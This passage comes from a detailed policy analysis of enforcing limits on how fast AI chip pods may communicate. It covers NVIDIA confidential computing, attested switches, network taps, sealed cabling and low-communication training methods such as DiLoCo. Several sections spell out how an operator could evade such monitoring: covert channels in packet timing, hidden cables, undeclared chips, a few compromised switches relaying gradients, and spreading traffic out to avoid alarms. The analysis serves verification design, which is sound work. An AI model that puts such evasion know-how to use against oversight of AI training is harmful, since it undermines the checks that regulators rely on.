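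A hidden cable is a greater danger than a message hidden in permitted traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a note by nacicankaya on devices that copy network traffic for inspectors, describes how an operator could encode information in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. It estimates that about 100 bits per second might get through a well-designed device at the edge of a data centre. The estimate is untested, but it is a ten-thousandth of what the cap already allows. An ordinary Ethernet cable in a forgotten management port would carry ten million times as much as those hidden messages.

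Inspections also cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. A government could therefore comply with the cap in its declared data centres and connect undeclared chips at full speed elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

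### A test with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype in 2026, under Scher's supervision. They rented two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, and measured the traffic between them. Training a model with 8 billion parameters produced 2 to 3 GB/s on average, while answering text questions produced about 10 KB/s. They recommend a default threshold of 1 to 10 Mb/s and, for this particular setup, a hard cap of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s).

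They also tried a low-communication method that combined the servers' results only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which the monitoring software detected easily. But a developer who knew about the alarm could send the same data slowly over a longer period, and a hard cap would force them to do so anyway. The test therefore shows only that the alarm catches a developer who doesn't try to hide the bursts.

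The prototype provides no security against a dishonest operator. Its software runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so the speed alarm can miss short bursts until total traffic reaches 2 GB in an hour and sets off a separate alarm. A physical limiter would avoid both problems.

### Whether text still fits under the cap

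The comparison between training and inference has become less favourable since 2024, because chips now run models much faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeated the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. On recent hardware, each GPU can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed and 2 bytes per token, 72 GPUs need about 1.4 MB/s, which is more than 11 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested for 128 chips and also exceeds the prototype's hard cap of 1 MB/s.

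Gradients for the same model total 1.34 TB per step. If a step takes ten seconds, ordinary training needs 134 GB/s in each direction, about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text. But if the developer reduces communication 10,000-fold, as Scher and Thiergart assumed, training needs 13.4 MB/s, less than ten times as much as text. A cap high enough to let these GPUs answer users at full speed would then slow the training run about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

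Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their estimates as imprecise, and 10,000 tokens per second is near the upper end of the measurements they cite. Compressing the text would also reduce the bandwidth needed. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could shrink to less than one bit each, which seems optimistic for varied text. At one bit per token, the 72 GPUs would need 90 KB/s and the gap would widen to about 150-fold. Compression was an extra safety margin in the 2024 proposal, but with recent chips the hundredfold slowdown probably depends on it.

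Operators would certainly have to change how they package text. OpenAI's format for sending answers to other companies' software adds a wrapper of about 250 bytes to each token. nacicankaya estimated that 256 GPUs running DeepSeek's models would produce 96 MB/s in this format, so 128 GPUs would produce 48 MB/s, more than the low-communication training run needs. Operators would have to send bare tokens through the limiter and add the wrappers outside the pod. Without this fairly simple software change, a cap based on present traffic would be too high to prevent that training run.

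### Larger pods, images and other uses

A limit of 128 chips may already be too low for efficient inference. According to the figures nacicankaya uses, DeepSeek has run V3 and R1 with 18 servers working together to write answers and four to read questions. With eight chips per server, that makes 176 chips. DeepSeek could not easily put the two groups in separate pods, because the chips that read a question send the chips that write the answer their intermediate results, which are far larger than the text.

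Manufacturers are also building larger groups of closely connected chips. An NVL72 rack would fit within a limit of 128, but Google connects more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in one pod. A developer could complete a leading training run inside such a pod without sending anything outside it, so a cap on outside traffic would have no effect until inspectors made Google divide its pods. Scher and Thiergart suggest making a pod smaller when its operator wants to process more text per chip. That would keep the cap tight but often make inference less efficient.

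Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to handle images, audio and video, which take up much more space than text. They suggest keeping most pods to text and giving inspectors closer oversight of the few that produce anything else. Pods could also accept images but produce only text, if the limits on incoming and outgoing data were different.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the concern about images largely resolved. In their tests, image and video generation both stayed below 1 MB/s. A model producing one image every two seconds peaked at about 700 KB/s, and video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. But those tests used four GPUs, whereas Scher and Thiergart's 2024 cap of 125 KB/s applies to a pod of 128. The measured traffic suggests about 1.4 MB per image, which would take 11 seconds to leave the pod under that cap. A pod of H100s could therefore deliver only five or six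 such images a minute. Stronger compression would raise the number, but a commercial image service could hardly operate at that rate.

A limit could also harm scientific computing. O'Gara and colleagues ask how a regulator could use network equipment to enforce a limit without harming other work that relies on that equipment. Weather models, for example, also run on many chips that exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test such programs, so it's unclear how many legitimate users would need exemptions. Each exempt cluster would have the fast links that training needs, so inspectors would have to monitor its use in some other way.

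### How quickly a government could leave

A limit that is easy to reverse might make governments more willing to sign. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a change in domestic priorities could lead a government to abandon the agreement, much as the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

The operator would still have all its chips installed and running, and would only have to restore the fast links. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s could then perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under two days, and train a model like Llama 3.1 in about 70 days. Cameras would reveal the change immediately, but other governments would have only that long to respond, or less if the cluster were larger or its chips newer.

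Inspectors could gain time by removing the fast network equipment from the site, so that a government leaving the agreement would first have to replace it. But the pods would lose the high-speed periods they need to load models, so operators would have to bring models in on disks. Inspectors would then have to check every outgoing disk for gradients.

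## Switches, adapters and cables that prove nothing about themselves

Both the fixed set and the slow link between pods require knowing which chips are connected. In a fixed set, each chip must verify what is at the other end of a link before sending data. For a slow link, inspectors must verify that the pod has no faster one. The adapters, switches and cables between servers may come from different manufacturers, and the owner can rearrange them at any time.

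O'Gara and colleagues want evidence about the layout partly because a developer could otherwise report selectively. If a regulator collected signed totals of the computing each chip had done, every total could be accurate and half of a training run could still be missing, because half of the chips never sent a report.

### Four pods that report truthfully

Hosts, adapters and switches have information only about their own connections. Even combined, their reports may not give the size of a cluster, as a small example shows.

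A company declares four pods of 72 chips and tells the regulator that each works alone. Every pod has its own network switch, and one cable leads out of the pod. The regulator asks every device for a signed report. Each chip reports approved firmware and 71 peers, and each adapter reports a connection to its pod's switch. Each switch reports 72 adapters and one device that has not proved its identity.

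All of these reports are true, but the four unidentified devices are a single unattested switch, so the effective cluster has 288 chips instead of 72. The regulator might assume that they are four separate connections to the internet. More reports from the same devices wouldn't help, because none of them has any information about what lies beyond the switch.

One cable per pod can be enough to keep the pod's chips busy. In the example of the 100-billion-parameter model, 40 GB/s in each direction is sufficient if communication overlaps perfectly with computing, and a single 400 Gb/s cable carries 50 GB/s.

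The regulator could get a complete map only if every link had an attested device at each end and the two devices' reports matched. It could then follow the links until none led anywhere new. A single unidentified device makes the count uncertain. To be safe, the regulator could treat all pods with an unidentified neighbour as one cluster, which gives the correct count of 288 here. But almost every honest data centre has an outside connection, so this rule would treat them as one cluster too unless it ignored links too slow for training. The regulator would then have to verify the speed of each link instead of the identity of whatever is behind it.

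### Three classes of weakness

An unattested component can relay traffic between groups that are supposed to be separate. An identity check at the start of a connection doesn't prevent this, so a design has to encrypt every message for its permitted recipient. Without this encryption, the regulator has to assume the component may be connected to anything.

Encryption can't completely block traffic through the host processor, because the chip needs that route for ordinary work. The design also needs either a limit on how much readable data can leave the chip or control over the software that receives it.

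A few compromised devices could also link many unaltered ones. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this could greatly reduce the cost of getting around a limit. Suppose a company has 100 pods of 72 chips and tampering costs $50,000 per device. If every chip enforces a rule on its own computing, the company would have to alter all 7,200 chips to defeat it, at a cost of $360 million. If one altered device per pod is enough to carry gradients between pods, the cost falls to $5 million.

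Inspections become harder for the same reason. If the company has to alter every chip, an inspector who takes apart a single one will find the tampering, assuming it leaves visible traces. If only 100 of the 7,200 chips are altered, the inspector has to take apart about 210 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

A designer can make this approach more expensive by limiting how fast each device can send data out of the pod. If each altered device can send b bytes per second, and the pod has to send D bytes for every T seconds of computing, a pod needs

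D / (T × b)

altered devices to keep all its chips busy. With the example model's 200 GB gradient, five seconds of computing and a limit of 1 GB/s per device, that is 40 of the 72. But the limit must be somewhere the tampering doesn't reach, for instance in a separate device on the cable, because an altered chip may ignore its own limit.

### How NVIDIA protects several GPUs at once

NVIDIA's confidential computing is the closest existing product to a protected group of chips. It lets a customer run software on someone else's server without letting the server's operator read the data. The software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the host processor shields that machine's memory from everything else on the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to its chips.

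On the Hopper generation, a virtual machine can have either one protected GPU or all eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in a server. In the eight-GPU mode, the system encrypts data between the host and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance, and that attestation measures both the GPUs and the switches. The mode's security therefore depends on giving one customer the whole group and checking every device in it.

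Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and up to eight GPUs can belong to one virtual machine. NVIDIA seems to have finished this feature fairly recently. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025, but release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A later NVIDIA article, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, lists support for up to eight on B200 and B300 servers.

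| | Hopper, eight-GPU mode | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Encryption between host and GPU | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption of NVLink | No | Yes |
| Attestation of the GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| Attestation of the switches | Yes | Not of their routing |

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests on a B300 server that show the practical consequences of the change in the last row. Yin and Wang work on confidential computing at the company Phala, so they have a commercial interest in it, but they are open about what is missing. The server's operator runs the software that divides the NVLink network into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The customer can check the GPUs and see which ones are in its group, but it can't verify the software that created the group or the routing tables, which determine where a switch sends data.

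The grouping worked in the tests. Two customers with two GPUs each could use the same server at once, and each saw only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 GB/s. A software bug prevented testing computation on all eight GPUs together. *The Serialized Bridge* also reports that the operator can set up or dissolve a group in 10 to 20 seconds.

NVIDIA designed Blackwell's system to protect a customer from the server's operator, but a regulator enforcing a connection limit would need protection from both, and in a large AI company they are often the same party. The customer has to take control of the switches on trust, and under a connection limit the company being inspected would have that control. NVLink encryption would still stop a GPU outside the group from reading the group's data, wherever a switch sent it. But the operator could form a different group for the next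 job, and a regulator would learn of it only by asking for new evidence. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time check at start-up, which is reasonable for a customer about to hand over a secret model but too infrequent for a regulator.

### Where the protection ends

The protection covers one server. According to NVIDIA's release notes, confidential computing is incompatible with direct transfers between a GPU and a network adapter. Data for another server therefore go first to the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts them. The customer's software determines whether they are encrypted again before they reach the network. This is fine for the customer, who controls that software, but not for a regulator, because the host route stays open.

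Confidential mode slows the host route. Yin and Wang measured transfers from a B300 to its host at 57 GB/s in normal mode and 12 GB/s in confidential mode. They didn't test eight GPUs sending at once, but at 12 GB/s each, the GPUs could move the 200 GB gradient to the host in about two seconds, well within the five seconds of computing in the example.

The slowdown also depends heavily on software. Yin and Wang reached 40 GB/s from the GPU to the host by organising transfers better. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with theirs. NVIDIA plans to let GPUs and host processors exchange encrypted data directly, which would avoid the staging area in memory that causes much of the delay. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat current speeds as a cap, because NVIDIA and its customers want to eliminate the slowdown.

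Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside the protection's scope, but it does cover basic ones, such as attaching a recording device to the connection between host and GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU also closes its debugging port and restricts what remote-management equipment can read. These measures would suit a connection limit well, since they account for routes that nobody uses for ordinary computing.

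For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA claims the first trusted execution environment (a protected area like the confidential virtual machine) to cover a whole rack. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and 36 NVLink switches, so complete evidence for one rack would have to cover 144 devices. Yin and Wang measured earlier generations, so their results don't show how well this works. The protected group would be nine times as large as on Blackwell, but a regulator would still need to know what the rack's network adapters are connected to.

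### Why a switch that adds gradients has to read them

NVIDIA's NVLink switches can add partial results together, which reduces traffic. Suppose eight chips each hold 2 GB of partial results and all need the sum. If the switch does the adding, each chip sends about 2 GB and receives the sum. If the chips instead pass portions around a ring, each sends 3.5 GB.

The switch has to decrypt the numbers before adding them, because the sum of two messages encrypted with AES-GCM doesn't decrypt to the sum of their contents. The receiver would also reject an altered message, so the switch needs keys both to read the incoming messages and to produce a valid new one. Some other forms of encryption allow addition without decryption.

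A switch that adds up the chips' data is a very attractive target because it handles every chip's contribution and produces the total, which a developer would want to pass to another pod. Compromising one such switch could be as useful as compromising a chip, even if no chip in the pod were compromised. A switch that only forwards encrypted data can delay or lose it but can't read it.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that Blackwell puts the switch outside the trusted part of the system, so confidential mode turns off addition in the switch. They say Hopper includes its switches in the trusted part, so it can keep the feature. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes fit poorly with the claim about Hopper, though not the one about Blackwell, because they list the relevant programming functions as unsupported in Hopper's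 eight-GPU mode too. NVIDIA may have added support later, or its own communication library may not need those functions.

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells AI services that run in confidential mode. They found that Blackwell keeps 89% of its NVLink bandwidth for large transfers in this mode, but each exchange takes 10 to 15 microseconds longer. Hopper shows almost the same delay without encrypting NVLink, so encryption probably isn't the main cause. At 15 microseconds per exchange, the 320 exchanges in each step of the tensor-parallel example would add about 5 milliseconds. Splitting the batch into many small portions would multiply the number of exchanges and therefore the total delay.

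Training as a whole slowed by much more, between 18% and 32% in the four comparisons. These figures come from one run per setting. They overstate the slowdown from encrypted links alone because they cover the entire confidential system, including the slow path to the host. A connection limit could use encrypted links without the rest of that system.

### What a switch can prove and a cable cannot

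Attestation between the parts of a server often uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver uses SPDM to set up an encrypted session with the GPU. A switch or adapter can also use SPDM if its manufacturer has built in a protected key.

The device first presents a chain of certificates that links its public key to the manufacturer. After proving that it holds the matching private key, it can supply signed measurements of its firmware and settings and agree on keys for an encrypted session. A regulator could learn from this that a switch is a particular model from a known company and is running approved firmware.

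Confirming that firmware is approved is less informative for a switch than for an accelerator, because a switch sends data wherever its routing table directs, and the operator normally controls the table. SPDM provides a way to report such settings, but the manufacturer decides which ones the device measures. Routing tables also change whenever a cable fails or a technician adds a server, so the regulator couldn't compare them with a fixed list of approved versions. It would need a rule, such as one forbidding routes out of the declared group, and a trustworthy program to check each new table against the rule.

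*The Serialized Bridge* suggests a similar fix for NVIDIA's servers. The software that controls the switches would move into a virtual machine that can attest to itself, and would sign the routing information. This seems feasible for eight GPUs in one server but would be harder for a data centre with equipment from several suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues list securely identifying such mixed equipment as an open problem.

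A passive cable can't be authenticated because it has no processor to run the protocol and no private key to sign a random number. It may have a serial number printed on it or stored in its plug, but nothing proves that the number belongs to that cable. An optical module with its own electronics could in principle hold a key, but its signature would identify only the module and wouldn't show where the fibre goes.

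The devices at the two ends of a cable could measure how long a signed reply takes. O'Gara and colleagues describe this technique for estimating a chip's distance from a server in a known place. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, so a slow reply could reveal a long detour. But a prompt reply wouldn't prove that the cable connects only those two devices.

A cable between two attested devices doesn't need to be attested itself if the devices encrypt what they send. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each end counts the messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone resends it. The cable can still fail to deliver the data, but anyone else who receives the data can't use it. Undeclared cables remain a problem because there may be no trustworthy device at either end.

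### Fast networks from outside US control

The US government could require American manufacturers to build attestation into every switch and adapter they export. This would have the most effect if buyers had no other supplier, but Huawei already sells an alternative. Its CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, connects 384 of its Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 host processors through Huawei's own network.

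Huawei gives each accelerator's speed on this network as 392 GB/s in one direction. That is almost twice the 200 GB/s of an H800, but less than half the 900 GB/s of a Blackwell GPU. The Huawei system connects more than five times as many accelerators as NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which connects 72 GPUs at full speed. Huawei compensates for having weaker chips than NVIDIA's best by connecting more of them, which is the kind of aggregation a connection limit is supposed to prevent.

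The system's fast internal network uses Huawei's own protocol, and NVIDIA GPUs have no port for it, so the system isn't a ready-made replacement for NVIDIA's switches. But each accelerator also has a 400 Gb/s connection to a second network based on Ethernet, which equipment from many suppliers can use. A company could use ordinary adapters to connect NVIDIA chips through Chinese Ethernet switches, and an American rule on switches wouldn't apply.

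So a limit that depends on attested switches needs either Chinese participation or a way for chips to refuse data from any switch that can't prove its identity. Huawei could implement SPDM, which is a public standard, but agreeing on whose certificates count would be harder. The US government would hardly trust a switch because Huawei had signed its certificate, and the Chinese government has equal reason to doubt a signature from NVIDIA.

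### Encryption and attested switches

End-to-end encryption between chips avoids most of these disputes, because the switches and cables can then come from anyone. It works well against relaying by unattested components, provided the chips' owner doesn't control the keys. It doesn't protect against a compromised chip that legitimately holds a key, and chips can still communicate through their hosts unless the limit covers that route too.

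Attested switches work less well as a general solution, because one unattested switch can leave the map incomplete. They are more useful inside a rack, where the manufacturer supplies all the parts and the number of switches is known. There, a regulator might accept a switch that reads and adds gradients for the sake of speed. Outside the rack, it would be safer to let switches carry only encrypted data and to assume the worst about what they connect to.

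### Independent network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link so that someone else can examine it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from RAND, treats taps as one of six separate ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Taps vetted by both sides would intercept data passing between chips, and inspectors would check whether the data matched the declared use.

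A tap is useful because it works independently of the chip. A compromised accelerator can sign false reports, but any gradients it sends over the tapped link still have to pass through the tap. So does any data sent over that link after passing through the host. Baker and colleagues also say that some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chip.

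How much data the taps must store depends heavily on where they are. VentureBeat lists a Rubin NVL72 rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 260 TB/s. At full speed, a complete copy of one day's traffic would be about 22 million terabytes, so taps inside the rack would have to store samples or short digital fingerprints. The rack's network adapters carry about a ninth as much. If the pod is allowed only 1 Mb/s in each direction, a day's traffic in both directions is about 22 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

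Encryption between chips also limits what taps can do. Without the keys, a tap can count the bytes and record when they passed, but it can't read them. That is enough to check a speed limit at the edge of a pod. To confirm which model the chips were training, inspectors need readable data, and the developer will worry about its model leaking. Baker and colleagues propose analysing such data on small, physically secured clusters that both sides trust, which nobody has built yet.

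Baker and colleagues also say that designing suitable taps is an open challenge, as is confirming from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. They expect that developers could circumvent the checks that chips and attached devices perform until such problems are substantially closer to being solved. A tap that only measures speed avoids the hardest of these problems, so it could be deployed much sooner than one that identifies the work, but it reveals less.

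### Sealed cabling

A tap can't detect traffic on a cable it isn't attached to. Inspectors could enclose the declared cables in sealed ducts and close off unused ports, so that any change to the wiring would break a seal. Of these measures, only sealing gives some assurance about passive cables, because it relies on evidence that nobody has touched the cable instead of proof from the cable itself.

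A technician has to break a seal to replace a failed part such as an adapter, and if an inspector must attend each repair, the chips may stand idle for days. If repairs are frequent, a deliberate change might also go unnoticed among the many broken seals. Sealing is therefore most practical where there are few cables. A rack can have a single casing around its internal wiring and one sealed link to the outside, with the speed limiter and the tap under the same seal. Cameras could cover the rest of the room.

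The seal wouldn't reveal that someone had altered a device before the inspectors arrived. An altered device inside the casing would still have to send its data through the sealed link, where the limiter would slow that data along with all other traffic. How much this helps depends on how much data the pods need to exchange to train together.

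## Training that needs little communication

Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges a complete gradient at every step, which is far too much data for a slow link. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that let distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging hundreds or thousands of times less data. The researchers mostly wanted access to cheaper hardware and more electricity, but their methods work just as well when the link is slow because a regulator has limited it.

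### Why developers train in several places

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that large training runs normally rely on fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. Even Meta's cluster was not very stable, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1, or about one every three hours. Because the chips work in step, a fault in one can hold up all the others.

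The limited electricity available at any one site is another reason to spread out a training run. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says five gigawatts is hard to find in one place in the United States, but easier to find across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

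*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects two kinds of developer to train across several sites: large cloud companies with their own data centres, and communities that pool their chips over the internet. The companies can pay for fast fibre, so they may not need to reduce communication much. According to the technical notes in *multicluster training*, Google has run ordinary synchronised training across data centres. Internet communities can't do the same. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 by ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years over typical home connections, which upload at about 60 Mb/s.

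### DiLoCo step by step

Most recent work builds on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure in equations. All pods start with the same parameters, θ, and each has its own share of the training text.

1. Each pod trains its copy of the model for H steps in the ordinary way, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and the copies drift apart as they go on.
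2. Each pod subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. For pod m, the difference is Δ<sub>m</sub> = θ − θ<sub>m</sub>, which has one value per parameter, like a gradient.
3. The pods exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>M</sub>) / M, where M is the number of pods.
4. An outer update applies the average to the old parameters, θ. Every pod receives the result and starts the next round from it.

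Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after the inner steps it is 0.90 in one pod and 0.94 in another. It has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. The simplest outer update subtracts that average from the starting value and gives 0.92, the same as averaging the two copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each outer update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Its developers found that this produced a much better model than simple averaging.

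The pods now communicate once every H steps. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo lost only a little quality with H as high as 500, which cuts traffic 500-fold. The loss arises because the pods' parameters diverge between communications, so their changes partly conflict when combined.

In the terms used for ordinary training, a pod had to send D bytes for every T seconds of computing. If it now communicates once every H steps and compresses the data by a factor of c, the link speed that keeps it fully busy falls from D/T to

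D / (c × H × T)

The example model of 100 billion parameters needs 40 GB/s in ordinary training. With 500 inner steps and no compression, it needs 80 MB/s, which is less than a gigabit per second.

### Making the exchange smaller

Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. Developers often exchange gradients at 32 bits per value, and some DiLoCo runs have used 8 or 4 bits instead. Sparsification sends only some of the values, usually the largest.

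*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called SparseLoCo. The method divides the parameter differences into blocks of 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each. Each kept value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. A block therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Compared with the 2-byte numbers in the example model, the reduction is 73-fold.

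SparseLoCo stores the unsent 98% of values in a buffer on each pod, because losing them for good would do a lot of damage. It adds most of the buffer to the next round's differences, a technique called error feedback. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction builds up until it is large enough to send.

### Spreading the exchange over time

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but all of it still comes at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The pods keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the combined result a few steps late. Epoch AI estimates that this method needs about 100 times less communication than ordinary data parallelism when the fragments use 4-bit numbers.

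The 2026 version by Douillard, Rush and colleagues uses 24 fragments and exchanges each one every 24 steps, so it sends one fragment at every step. Each fragment has two steps to arrive. For the example model, a fragment would be about 8 GB. Spreading out the traffic also removes the bursts that set off Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm.

In the same version, pods also don't need to keep pace with one another. Each pod sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which combines those that arrive within a short waiting period and continues without the rest. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent faults, eight pods spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips.

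The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips. Each pod copies its parameters into its host's memory, and fragments of them travel from there over the data-centre network. A rule that covers only links between accelerators would not apply to this traffic.

### From INTELLECT-1 to the runs of 2026

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, tried DiLoCo over the internet in 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites took 100 inner steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers. Lidin and colleagues report about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of communication per round, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

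Google's largest published test trained a model with 12 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the training ran across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a separate simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary data parallelism.

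Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is much larger, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join, and an average of 17 sites contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20. A program scored each site's contributions to keep out careless or dishonest participants. A company evading a connection limit wouldn't need this scoring because it would own all the pods.

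| Run | Parameters | Sites | Reported link speed | Reduction in data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Ordinary internet | About 400-fold |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | 4 | 2–5 Gb/s | About 240-fold, in simulation |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 Mb/s in, 110 Mb/s out | About 4,400-fold |

Covenant-72B's chips computed for 20 minutes per round and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. But the reported link speeds seem too slow for 70 seconds of communication. Each site's compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes over two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s. Downloading the updates of 19 other sites at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes. The figures roughly agree if the speeds are per GPU, since a site's eight GPUs could then receive 4 Gb/s in total.

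Those downloads also mean that incoming traffic falls much less than outgoing traffic. Each site sends about 4,400 times less data than it would with 32-bit gradients at every step, but it receives up to 19 updates instead of one average. Compared with 16-bit gradients, incoming traffic falls only about 115-fold. A central server could add up the updates and send back one compressed result, probably with some loss of quality.

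0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model than any of these in July 2025, with 107 billion parameters over 1 Gb/s connections and 357 times more efficient communication. The claim comes from a press release in which the company complains about the attention Covenant-72B received. The company said it would retrain the model in public and then release its parameters and test results, so outsiders had little way to check the original's quality.

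### How much quality the models lose

Google made the cleanest comparison by training the same kind of model with a low-communication method and with ordinary training. Douillard reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% and 64.4%, respectively. For a smaller model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found 69.8% against 70.1% on text and practically no difference on images. These tests used at most eight pods.

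Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The comparison shows that such a run can produce a useful model. It doesn't measure how much the slow links reduced quality, because LLaMA 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B had different and partly newer training data. An earlier internet-trained model, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience from Nous Research, scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

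Training becomes less efficient as pods are added. Epoch AI concludes from a 2025 study of DiLoCo's scaling by Charles and colleagues that going from one pod to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 pods would need six times as much computing as a centralised one. A run with 100 pods would need about 2.4 times as much, so it would achieve as much as a centralised run with about 41 pods' worth of chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues are more optimistic because they find that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Nobody has published a test with hundreds of pods and a frontier-sized model that could settle this.

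Either way, a factor of 2.4 is a large penalty for a company choosing where to build, but a government with no legal way to train the model could tolerate it. The factor is also far below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

### How far such runs trail the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation in training as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close this gap. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs.

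Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. A network with $30 billion of equipment, as Bitcoin has, could do far more. But Epoch AI doubts that the 20-fold growth will continue, and thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to catch up this decade.

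This is reassuring about volunteers and small companies, but less so about a government or large company that already owns the chips. Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't be the constraint, and attributes the gap mainly to the difficulty of collecting enough computing power. A company with 100 declared pods under a connection limit has already collected that computing power.

The gap also matters less if the legal ceiling is well below the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10<sup>24</sup> operations that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, with an average of fewer than 160 chips contributing at a time. Its published batch sizes and round times imply about 80 days of continuous training.

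### Training that consists mostly of inference

Developers do a growing share of their training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a set of problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which takes more GPU time than the training step that follows, according to Epoch AI.

A pod that generates attempts needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copy is often two to five updates old, so the chips can keep working while new parameters arrive.

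Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, while a smaller group of chips trained it. The system discarded sets of attempts that all got the same score, since the model can't learn anything from comparing them. This shifted even more of the work to inference, which used about four times as much computing as training.

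INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so it is evidence about improving a model rather than building one from scratch. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was a larger run of a similar kind, but Prime Intellect trained it in one place, which suggests that a developer with a choice still prefers fast links.

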